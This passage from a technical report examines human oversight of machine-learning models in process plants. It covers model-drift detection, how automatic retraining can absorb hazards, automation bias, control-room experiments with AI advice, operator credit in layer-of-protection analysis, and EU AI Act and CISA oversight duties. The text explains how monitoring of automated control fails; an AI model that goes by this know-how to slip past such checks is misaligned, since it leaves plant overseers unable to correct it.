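Laboratory samples provide a check that doesn't use the plant's own sensors, but they are slow. If a soft sensor and the laboratory normally differ by about 0.5 percentage points of purity, one sample is enough to detect an error of two points. A lasting error of half a point takes about nine samples to establish, or three days at one sample per eight-hour shift.

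A prediction-error chart tracks the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. Single errors are noisy, so engineers filter them, for example with

filtered error = 0.1 × newest error + 0.9 × previous filtered error.

Suppose the vessel's ten-minute temperature predictions are typically wrong by 0.5 K in either direction. An alarm on single errors, set at three times that (1.5 K), would rarely detect a lasting shift of 0.5 K. The filtered error varies much less, so its alarm can be set at 0.34 K and would detect the same shift after about 12 predictions, or two hours. These figures assume that successive errors are independent. In practice, each error tends to resemble the one before, so the limits have to be wider.

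A feedback loop can prevent this chart from showing that the model is wrong, so engineers should also chart how much the loop corrects the model's setting. After the operator closed the vessel's bypass, that correction rose from zero to 6 kg per second.

A small planned test shows whether the plant still responds as the model predicts. Operators raise the vessel's water flow by 1 kg per second for ten minutes and leave everything else alone, including the feedback loop and the bypass. The vessel should cool by about 1 K. If it cools by only half that, the jacket may have fouled or someone may be offsetting the change. Repeating the test at random times helps separate the response from other disturbances. The test cannot reveal a bypass that stays open, because the extra water has the same effect either way, so operators still need the heat balance.

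Some automatic methods also need such movement. In *Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, Zhai and Shardt simulated a stirred reactor and introduced a mismatch between plant and model. Their alarm sounded just over 13 minutes later. The method assumes that the control targets vary enough to reveal how the plant responds, but they may not when the plant is held at steady conditions.

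### What studies of model maintenance have found

Research on soft-sensor maintenance has mostly been about when to update a model. Chen and colleagues proposed a single index of prediction performance for this. Lu and Chiang (2018), in *Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry*, used two indicators: a form of novelty detection that checks the inputs in combination, and a filtered prediction error that shows a slow loss of accuracy. When an update was due, their method adjusted only the averages and spreads of the inputs and output and kept the fitted relation between them. On industrial data, this improved predictions without a rebuild. Where the original model was poor, the method alerted engineers that they needed to build a new one.

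This cautious update could still hide the vessel's bypass. If the crew opened the valve and left it open, the average metered flow would fall by 6 kg per second, and the update would treat the new average as normal. Shahid and colleagues go further, using four indicators to sort faults into short and prolonged ones and recommend an action for each.

*From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) follows a model through failure and repair at a 660 MW power station. The researchers trained two neural networks on January data to predict the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater, a heat exchanger in which soot collects. One network learned from two five-day batches and the other from two eight-day batches. The researchers counted a network as failed when its daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. Both networks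 worked well in January and failed between 7 and 10 April.

The researchers then retrained each network on the batch in which it had failed and the batch before it. They tried adjusting only the last layer, adjusting all layers, and combining several networks in an ensemble. The table gives the errors on the rest of the April data. The original test errors were about 0.038.

| Update method | Error, five-day batches | Error, eight-day batches |
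|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| All layers | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Ensemble | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is best for the shorter batches, but in their own figures updating only the last layer does better. Both results come from one plant and one failure, so neither is a good basis for choosing a method elsewhere. The cause of the failure is also unclear, because by April the plant's conditions had changed and the interval between data points had gone from ten minutes to eight. The ranking of the most important inputs hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have given any warning.

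The study reports no inspection of the preheater. With an error of 0.0384, the retrained network matched the preheater as it was in April, which is a good result if the preheater was in good condition but worrying if soot was blocking it.

*Adaptive Process Monitoring for Multimode Industrial Processes through Machine Learning*, by Cao, Ji and colleagues, describes a fully automated response to changes in the plant. The software monitors data from a refinery's catalytic cracking unit and builds a new soft sensor whenever it detects a change in the pattern. This reduced the error to 2.645, compared with 5.037 for a single model covering all conditions. The method is useful for a refinery that switches between known feedstocks, but it has no step for finding out why the pattern changed, so it would build a new model whether the cause was a new feedstock or a fault.

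### After the alarm: restore the plant or retrain the model

When a check shows that the plant and the model disagree, the first step is to suspend the model and let the fallback take over. Engineers then look for the cause by checking recent change forms and the linked log, then the balances and sensor calibrations, and finally the equipment itself.

| Cause | Record | Plant | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
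| A forgotten temporary change | Enter when it began and ended | Restore it | Keep it, unless it was trained during the change |
| A faulty sensor | Mark the bad readings | Repair the sensor | Keep it |
| Fouling or wear | Enter the condition found | Clean or repair it, or reduce production until then | Keep it |
| A sound change that nobody recorded | Complete the review and the form | Leave it as it is | Retrain on data from after the change |
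| Conditions that were rare in training | Note the conditions | Leave it as it is | Retrain with more examples |

*Physical AI* draws the same distinction for robots. A loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration, whereas a robot that sees a new type of bottle cap correctly but repeatedly fails on it may need more training.

Automatic retraining skips this diagnosis, so the model's baseline can come to include a hazard. Suppose scale builds up in the vessel's jacket over three months, so that the water warms by 9 K instead of 10 K. The reaction then needs 26.6 kg of water per second instead of 23.9. If software retrains the model every month, each version's error reaches only about 0.9 kg per second before the next version replaces it, so an alarm set for an error of 2 kg per second never sounds.

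Meanwhile the vessel is losing its spare cooling, as it did when the bypass closed. The most heat the water can remove falls from 1,200 kW to 1,080 kW after three months, and to about 1,020 kW once the water warms by only 8.5 K. The model's predictions remain accurate, but a modest surge in the reaction would now overheat the vessel. The bypass at Flixborough also held for two months before it failed, and a model retrained on data from those months would have detected nothing unusual.

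Engineers can remedy this by keeping some references that retraining cannot change. They can compare each new version with the first one they accepted, which in this case would show a difference of 2.7 kg per second and set off the alarm. They can also chart the spare cooling directly against a fixed minimum.

The vessel's original model needs retraining in any case, because its data came from months when the bypass was open. If the log or the heat balance shows which months those were, engineers can keep the data by adding the missing 6 kg per second to the old readings, though this correction is uncertain by about 1 kg per second. Otherwise they must collect new data with the bypass closed. *Physical AI* recommends testing a revised model on the conditions that caused the failure, on tasks the old model did well and on ordinary variation, using trials excluded from the training data. For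 the vessel, engineers would replay past upsets and then run the new model in advisory mode. Someone would confirm that the bypass is closed before the model controls the valve again.

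## How well people check and correct automated decisions

Handing a decision to a person makes it safer only if they correct more errors than they introduce. The handover calculations so far are based on a reviewer who corrects nine errors in ten. Whether operators come near that figure depends partly on what they can see and how recently they did the job themselves, and automation tends to leave them with less information and less recent practice.

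### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, mostly in abnormal conditions. Operators also get less practice for these tasks because the automation does the everyday work.

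Operators who only watch an automated process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

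The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The cooled vessel's operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip, and could spend all of it building up that picture.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants therefore use alarms to detect rare faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

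If a plant installed a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person checking it cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. On the vessel, a metered flow of 17.9 kg per second looked acceptable for months, but it became dangerous when someone closed a valve that no sensor monitored.

Bainbridge did not measure how much performance suffers, but did warn that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. This warning has probably become more pressing since then.

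### When the model and the person miss the same faults

Suppose 10,000 faults occur across many plants, and a model misses 2% of them, or 200. If a person checks every case and misses 10% regardless of what the model did, both miss 20 faults, or 0.2%. If the person misses half of the faults that the model missed, both miss 100, or 1%. That is five times as many. In general,

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(person misses, given that the model missed).

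A person's overall miss rate does not show how often they miss the faults that the model also misses. Suppose the model misses 200 of 10,000 faults. A person who misses 100 of those 200 and 900 of the other 9,800 has an overall miss rate of 10%, but misses half of the faults that the model missed. To find out what its checkers contribute, a plant has to test them on the faults its model gets wrong.

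Shared sensors, such as the vessel's flow meter, are the most obvious cause of this dependence. A second operator looking at the same screen would add little to the check.

People also come to depend on the model when they see its answer before forming their own. They then look for reasons it might be right and look where it points. Asking operators to write down their own judgement first would help, but it means doing the job twice, so it suits slow decisions such as whether to replace a bearing. Time pressure increases dependence because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. The pressure is usually greatest during upsets, when the model is also least reliable.

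People can also introduce errors. In the same example, the model correctly reports 9,800 faults. If the person wrongly dismisses 2% of those reports, 196 real faults go unanswered. An independent checker recovers only 180 of the faults the model missed, so the plant would be slightly worse off than with the model alone. With the dependent checker, who recovers 100, dismissing just over 1% of correct reports cancels the benefit. The crew at La Porte made this kind of error when they attributed real pressure alarms to a familiar nuisance. One remedy is to let operators add fault reports freely but require a second check before they dismiss one.

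### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to overlook a problem because the automation did not report it. Even diligent operators can develop it when errors are rare. If a model makes 100 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who checks them all finds an error about once in ten shifts. Most people would gradually check less, and nothing would correct the habit until a serious error got through.

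Models that warn of rare faults tend to teach operators to ignore them, because most of the warnings are false. Suppose one in every 1,000 cases has a fault, and the model detects 98% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 2% of healthy cases. In 10,000 cases it gives about ten correct warnings and 200 false ones. An operator who ignores a warning will therefore be right about 95% of the time. Despite the model's high accuracy, its warnings are hardly worth attention unless the plant can reduce the false alarms.

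Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because participants still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. A model that recommends a water flow is already choosing an action, even though a person still moves the valve.

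*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance on tasks where people were better than the AI and worsened it where the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so the average cannot predict the result in a particular control room, but it counts against the common assumption that adding a person can only help.

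### What credit an operator's response earns

Process engineers already put a number on the operator. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they take the frequency of an initial fault and multiply it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, the operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, and a trip fails one time in 100. The accident then happens

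0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

HSE's typical figure of one in ten for an operator's action applies only under certain conditions. According to slides from Purdue University, an alarm, rather than a reading on a screen, must alert the operator, and it must be in a place where someone is always present. The operator also needs procedures, training and about 20 minutes to respond. The analysis may count the operator only once, however many alarms sound, and it may not rely on equipment from the control loop whose failure started the event. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* requires a protection layer to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable.

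The Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, adds that the person must be physically able to carry out the action. It also says that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in.

Bridges and colleagues' analysis of storage spheres illustrates the independence condition. Operators have to switch away from a sphere before it runs low, and they use its level reading to judge when. The team did not count the ordinary low-level alarm as a protection layer because it was part of the cause. It accepted a second alarm as a possible layer because this alarm used the safety system's own level transmitters and left operators more than 60 minutes to switch. It still asked for the response to be added to a troubleshooting guide.

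Dependence can use up most of the credit. If half of the dangerous faults come from a sensor error that also misleads the operator completely, the operator's probability of failure becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The operator then reduces the risk by a factor of less than two instead of ten, and the accident happens about once in 1,800 years. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical acknowledge that safety teams often struggle to judge whether the credit is appropriate. They developed a method for assessing each alarm response step by step.

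Under these conditions, an operator who only approves a model's settings would earn no credit, because no alarm sounds when a setting is wrong and the operator usually judges it from the same readings the model uses.

### Control-room experiments in Turin and Dublin

The most relevant experiment on AI advice in a process plant comes from researchers at the Polytechnic of Turin, Technological University Dublin and their partners. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its design. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Each had about an hour of training and then faced three failures:

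- The pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump power meanwhile.
- A temperature controller failed in the heat recovery section and set off a flood of alarms. The control room could not repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague worked on it outside.

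The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before. The first had paper procedures and alarms that weren't ranked by importance. The second had the same procedures, but its alarms were coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI advice as well. The AI detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and gave a shortened procedure. A probabilistic model built on the plant's physics chose the steps, and a reinforcement-learning program suggested the exact setting. If that setting fell outside the probabilistic model's range, the participant saw only the range.

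In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared each group with the next, using data from 87 participants. Participants made an error if they failed to restore the tank pressure or let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm.

| Support added | Two tank failures | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | No significant change in errors | Fewer errors |
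| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one of the two, no significant change in errors | No significant change in errors |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, no significant change in errors | No significant change in speed or errors |

The AI helped with the two simpler failures, and in one of them it also led to less serious consequences. It gave no clear benefit in the alarm flood, where operators presumably needed help most. Colouring the alarms, a much simpler measure, reduced errors there.

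With about 21 people in each group, a fall from ten failures to five would not have been statistically significant, so the AI may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The benefit of alarm priorities is plausible but should be tested again.

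Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 23 people working without AI decision support with 25 who had it. Everyone had procedures on screen. Those with the AI were faster and followed the prescribed settings more accurately, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. They also reported a lighter workload, although only the reduction in frustration was statistically clear.

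People with the AI had lower situational awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. The paper's abstract reports an increase, but the comparison in the text shows a decrease. The researchers measured awareness partly by asking questions during each failure and scoring the answers. Some of the AI group's questions were about the AI's suggestion, so the scores may not be fully comparable. However, eye tracking also suggests lower awareness, because people with the AI looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the full procedures. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* reports that, among 46 participants, those using paper procedures had slightly better awareness than those using procedures on a screen. People may have less reason to work out the situation for themselves when help is convenient.

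During the alarm flood, the AI's recommended cooling setting kept changing, and participants could not follow it precisely. Abbas and colleagues suggest either fully automating such cases or handling them manually. A plant could automate that adjustment within fixed limits, but having an operator approve a new setting every few seconds would serve no purpose.

The same paper describes a separate model that used plant readings, alarms and the participants' actions to predict which of them would fail to handle the alarm flood. Its reported accuracy of 95.8% measures how well it predicted their performance, not any gain in safety. Such predictions could be used to bring in a colleague early, but the researchers left testing this to later work.

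In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion and that many preferred the ordinary procedures. Some turned to the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and stopped following the AI. During an alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to do so. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue.

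These participants were mostly students who had just been trained and knew that something would go wrong, so the experiment cannot measure how much skill operators lose over years or how much trust they build over months of good advice. Both effects could make experienced operators perform worse than the students in some respects, even though they know far more about their plant.

### Whether explanations help

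A common proposal is to give people explanations of the model's decisions so that they can catch its errors. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, participants who rated the AI as easier to understand also had better situational awareness. But the researchers did not compare versions with and without explanations, and people who understand the plant well may find the advice clearer. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

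One reason may be that an explanation uses the same data as the recommendation. While the bypass was open, the explanation for the low flow chosen by the vessel's model could have been that the temperature had always held steady at 17.9 kg per second. That was true, but it would have reassured the operator about a setting that depended on an open valve.

An explanation can also increase trust without improving judgement. Suppose a model gives 90 correct recommendations and ten wrong ones. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the correct ones and six of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 88 and nine respectively. They agree with the model more often and probably like it better, but they catch one error instead of four. A plant that tests explanations should therefore count accepted errors and rejected good advice separately, rather than rely on satisfaction surveys.

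Operators would gain more from information they can check. For the vessel, the screen could show the heat balance and the assumption behind the recommendation, which is that all cooling water passes through the meter. An operator who knows that a technician opened the bypass would see the conflict at once. Bainbridge went further, arguing that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even where other methods would be more efficient. Few plants would accept that loss of efficiency for every setpoint, but it may be worthwhile for the handful of decisions that need a person.

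### When the approver takes the blame

A person can formally be part of a decision and have almost no influence on it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements by what the person's answer can change. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the person makes one real choice after the machine has done its work. In involved interaction, the two exchange information repeatedly, and the person's answers change what the machine does next.

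For the vessel, accepting or rejecting a single proposed flow is trivial monitoring. Choosing between three flows, each with a predicted temperature, is endpoint action. Only involved interaction gives the model information that its sensors don't provide. For example, the model might prompt the operator to report whether anyone is working on the cooling line, then use the answer to calculate a new flow.

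Chiodo and colleagues group the ways human oversight fails into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They apply these categories to the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a human driver on board to intervene if needed. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly misclassified her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

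The driver was inattentive, but nobody can respond usefully with 0.2 seconds' warning, and the job required constant attention to a system that rarely needed it. Legal liability still fell on the driver, not the company. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a faulty system and so protects it. An operator who approves hundreds of settings a day could end up in the same position, because after a fatal accident the log would show that the operator had approved the setting that caused it.

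The paper recommends more than trivial monitoring where possible, but it notes that long exchanges can tire people and that responsibility becomes harder to trace when an outcome depends on many answers from both sides. The analysis is mainly theoretical and includes no trial of the three arrangements. In a plant, the extra questions would also have to fit within the process safety time.

If an operator approves 500 recommendations in a month and changes none, either the model was right every time or nobody was checking. Managers cannot tell which from the log alone, but they can find out by putting a few wrong recommendations into a simulator exercise. Doing this on the live plant would be a mistake even if it were safe because, as Bainbridge warns, people stop trusting a system when someone artificially increases its failures.

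### Conditions for a useful check

Even where a model scores better on average, plants may have reason to keep people involved. Operators hear a pump running roughly, talk to the technician who opened the bypass and remember that last week's delivery came from a new supplier. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that human variability is indispensable, because training, procedures and automation would not work without people who adapt them to circumstances. A checker who knows about an unrecorded change can catch the errors that the model makes without that information, so the two are less likely to fail together than if their errors were independent.

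If the vessel's operator knows about the bypass in 80% of the cases where it causes a model error, and acts on that knowledge, the operator misses only 20% of those errors. An operator with just the flow meter might miss nearly all of them. The benefit comes from what the operator knows, so it disappears if the plant moves the operator to a remote centre with only the data the model receives and no contact with the people outside.

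As the comparison with the process safety time shows, the operator needs time to use that knowledge. The operator also needs the authority to act on it. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power and a lack of courage among the causes of failed oversight. An operator who faces questions about every lost hour of production will hesitate to overrule a model that is usually right. Managers can make overruling the model easier by agreeing beforehand that an operator who switches to the fallback for a stated reason has acted correctly, even if the model turns out to be right.

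Independent information can come from the same checks that reveal unrecorded changes, such as a second flow meter or a laboratory sample. Sending someone to look at the valve also works, but only if the plant can spare a person during an upset.

Practice is probably the easiest condition to neglect, because a reliable model makes it look unnecessary. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as fixed responses. If the vessel's model hands control to the operators once a year and five crews share the work, each crew will have about one real takeover in five years. A simulator session every three months would give each crew 20 practice takeovers in the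 same period.

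## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Few official documents specify which plant decisions need a person. Laws mostly determine who must provide for human oversight, and technical standards determine how much evidence a safety function needs. Voluntary guidance comes closest to specifying what role the person should have. Laws bind the plant's owner. Standards are binding only where a law, contract or regulator relies on them, though inspectors often treat established ones as the measure of good practice. Owners can choose whether to follow guidance, but after an accident they may have to explain why they didn't.

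### Advice from nine security agencies

The most direct advice is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, which CISA wrote with two other American agencies and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls. They do not forbid such control, but they also do not list the control loops where they would allow it.

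Their advice depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, the plant can put them through its existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts on the process, they urge caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If it changes the control logic itself, they want intervention points, where a person must decide before the system continues. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger one.

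The model controlling the cooled vessel might need approval to set the flow below 21.9 kg per second, to continue after two thermometers give conflicting readings, or to keep control when the plant stops running steadily. The fallback would hold the temperature while approval was pending.

The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's outputs are no longer good or safe enough. The plant should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual operation, and its safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts with suppliers should let the owner switch AI features off. Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would help engineers later tell whether a person or the model moved a valve.

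The guidance sets no numerical limits for how many errors are acceptable or how quickly a person must be able to step in. Its only performance targets come from a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. Two plants could follow the same advice and choose very different thresholds, although control loops differ so much that a universal figure would probably be useless. The vessel's owner would have to work out its thresholds from the process safety time and the model's normal errors. Japanese authorities have gone further and published a procedure for setting how reliable a plant model must be.

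The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They point out that these models can produce plausible but false answers, and that their designers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The guidance doesn't define a safety decision. The read-only assistant that helps engineers trace the cause of a trip doesn't seem to make one, but Alhazmi's simulated supervisor, which could order a shutdown, does seem to, even though fixed software checked its proposals. Language models have improved a great deal since 2025 and make fewer such errors, but a safety decision still needs an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong, which better average performance does not provide.

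Everything in the guidance is voluntary. A disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing ones.

In the United States, NIST plans more detailed guidance. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced in April that the institute would write a "profile" of its general AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. The profile is to cover deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One of their examples is a plant monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside the region in which engineers verified the system, which is close to an operating envelope. Another is an optimiser that alerts human supervisors as its performance falls. The two-page note mainly invites companies and regulators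 to contribute. It contains no requirements, and NIST had not yet written the profile in April.

### When a plant model counts as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. When a plant model is high-risk, it is usually because it is a safety component. Lawmakers changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 because they feared it would cover too much. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

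The last clause matters most for plants, because suppliers sell most models that adjust setpoints as ways to save energy or make more product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) illustrate it with a household gas appliance. An AI system that makes the burner more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, since its failure would leave people cold or with a higher bill.

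The vessel's model is meant to set an economical water flow, but too little water overheats the contents. Whether the model qualifies may therefore depend on the trip. The European Commission says the danger must be more than theoretical. For infrastructure, it also tells assessors in its draft to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An owner with an independent, well-tested trip could reasonably argue that a wrong flow would cause a shutdown, not an accident. The argument would be much weaker if the trip relied on the same faulty sensor as the model.

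A safety component is high-risk only if it also qualifies through one of two routes. The infrastructure route covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, along with road traffic and digital infrastructure. Under the draft's interpretation, this route applies only when a national government has designated the operator a critical entity under a separate law on resilience. The table shows the result for different plants.

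| Plant | Position under the infrastructure route |
|---|---|
| Drinking-water works | Covered if the operator is a critical entity |
| Gas treatment plant or liquefied-gas terminal | Covered if the operator is a critical entity |
| Conventional power station | Covered if the operator is a critical entity |
| Nuclear power station | Nuclear safety components excluded; purely electrical parts may be covered |
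| Oil refinery | Excluded |
| Chemical works | Not among the listed sectors |

This route therefore does not cover refineries and chemical works, where a learned model could do some of the worst harm. European law on major accidents still applies to them, whatever kind of control the plant uses.

The draft's examples are not always consistent. Its list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that could lead to physical harm, yet it classes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline as not high-risk, because the tool does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. The draft also distinguishes between two uses of software that detects anomalies on an electricity grid, though an operator deciding on a shutdown might reasonably see no difference between them. The software is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical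 functions such as shutdown, but not when it merely adds to what a human operator considers.

A larger tension is that, for infrastructure, the draft counts only systems that directly perform a protective function, while the July amendment includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission wrote the draft before the amendment, so it will have to reconcile the two in the final guidelines.

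The other route covers safety components of products that already fall under European safety law, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but only if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software supplied later as an add-on, an update or a remote service can also count as a safety component. A vessel like the one in the example might be pressure equipment, but an owner who trains a model for a vessel already in service would need legal advice on whether the model is part of that product.

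Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by keeping a model in advisory mode or requiring human involvement, because neither changes what the system is for. Systems that perform only minor tasks, such as preparatory work, can be exempt, but the supplier must show that the system does nothing more. Splitting a system into a module that recommends and a module that acts does not avoid the rules either, because the two are assessed together.

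### What the Act asks of designers and users

A high-risk system is a regulated one, not a forbidden one. Article 14 of the Act sets out what its provider, the company that develops it, must do about human oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to a degree that suits its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the user to put in place. The people in charge must be able to:

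- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

For the vessel, a stop button that shut the water valve would fail the last condition. The button would have to hand control of the valve to the fallback controller. The article does not require a human to approve each action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it, and closed-loop operation is legal. It also sets no minimum response time, but a supplier would struggle to show that an operator with a stop button provides effective oversight when a fault reaches the trip in 90 seconds.

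The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest on the list, because operators can know about the bias and still stop checking.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, which here is the company that runs the plant. The company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. It must also tell workers before using the system at their workplace and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a plant, where a bypass can stay open for more than six months before anyone looks for it in the data.

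Another of these duties is relevant to unrecorded changes. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A flow reading that omits a quarter of the cooling water arguably fails that test. The article does not specify how to find such errors, so plants would have to rely on the heat balances and change forms to find them.

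A company that trains its own model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties. This may apply to many companies that run plants and think of themselves only as users of AI.

### When the European rules take effect

Neither article binds a plant yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 with these dates:

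| Route | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply with the requirements if it meets harmonised European standards, which turn general duties into specific tests. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers the provider's quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in development. For now, designers have no official test of whether the oversight of a plant model is good enough.

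The European Union applies the high-risk rules to models already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some municipal waterworks, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A gas plant that installs a closed-loop model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change of design. If it does, the rule gives owners a reason to keep an outdated model even when the plant's equipment has changed and the model needs updating.

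### Models built into machines

The European Union regulates machinery separately under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a summary on a compliance website. In a process plant, it might cover a packaged compressor whose built-in model detects dangerous vibration and stops the motor, but it would not usually cover a model that coordinates a whole chemical process.

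The July 2026 law took machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, that regulation thus becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. (EUROGIP is a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.)

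The change may leave a gap in the rules for users. The Commission must carry over the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so the compressor's manufacturer will have to design the machine for human oversight. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so the plant's duty to provide competent people with the authority to intervene will depend on general workplace safety law.

### Whether the Act's idea of risk fits a plant

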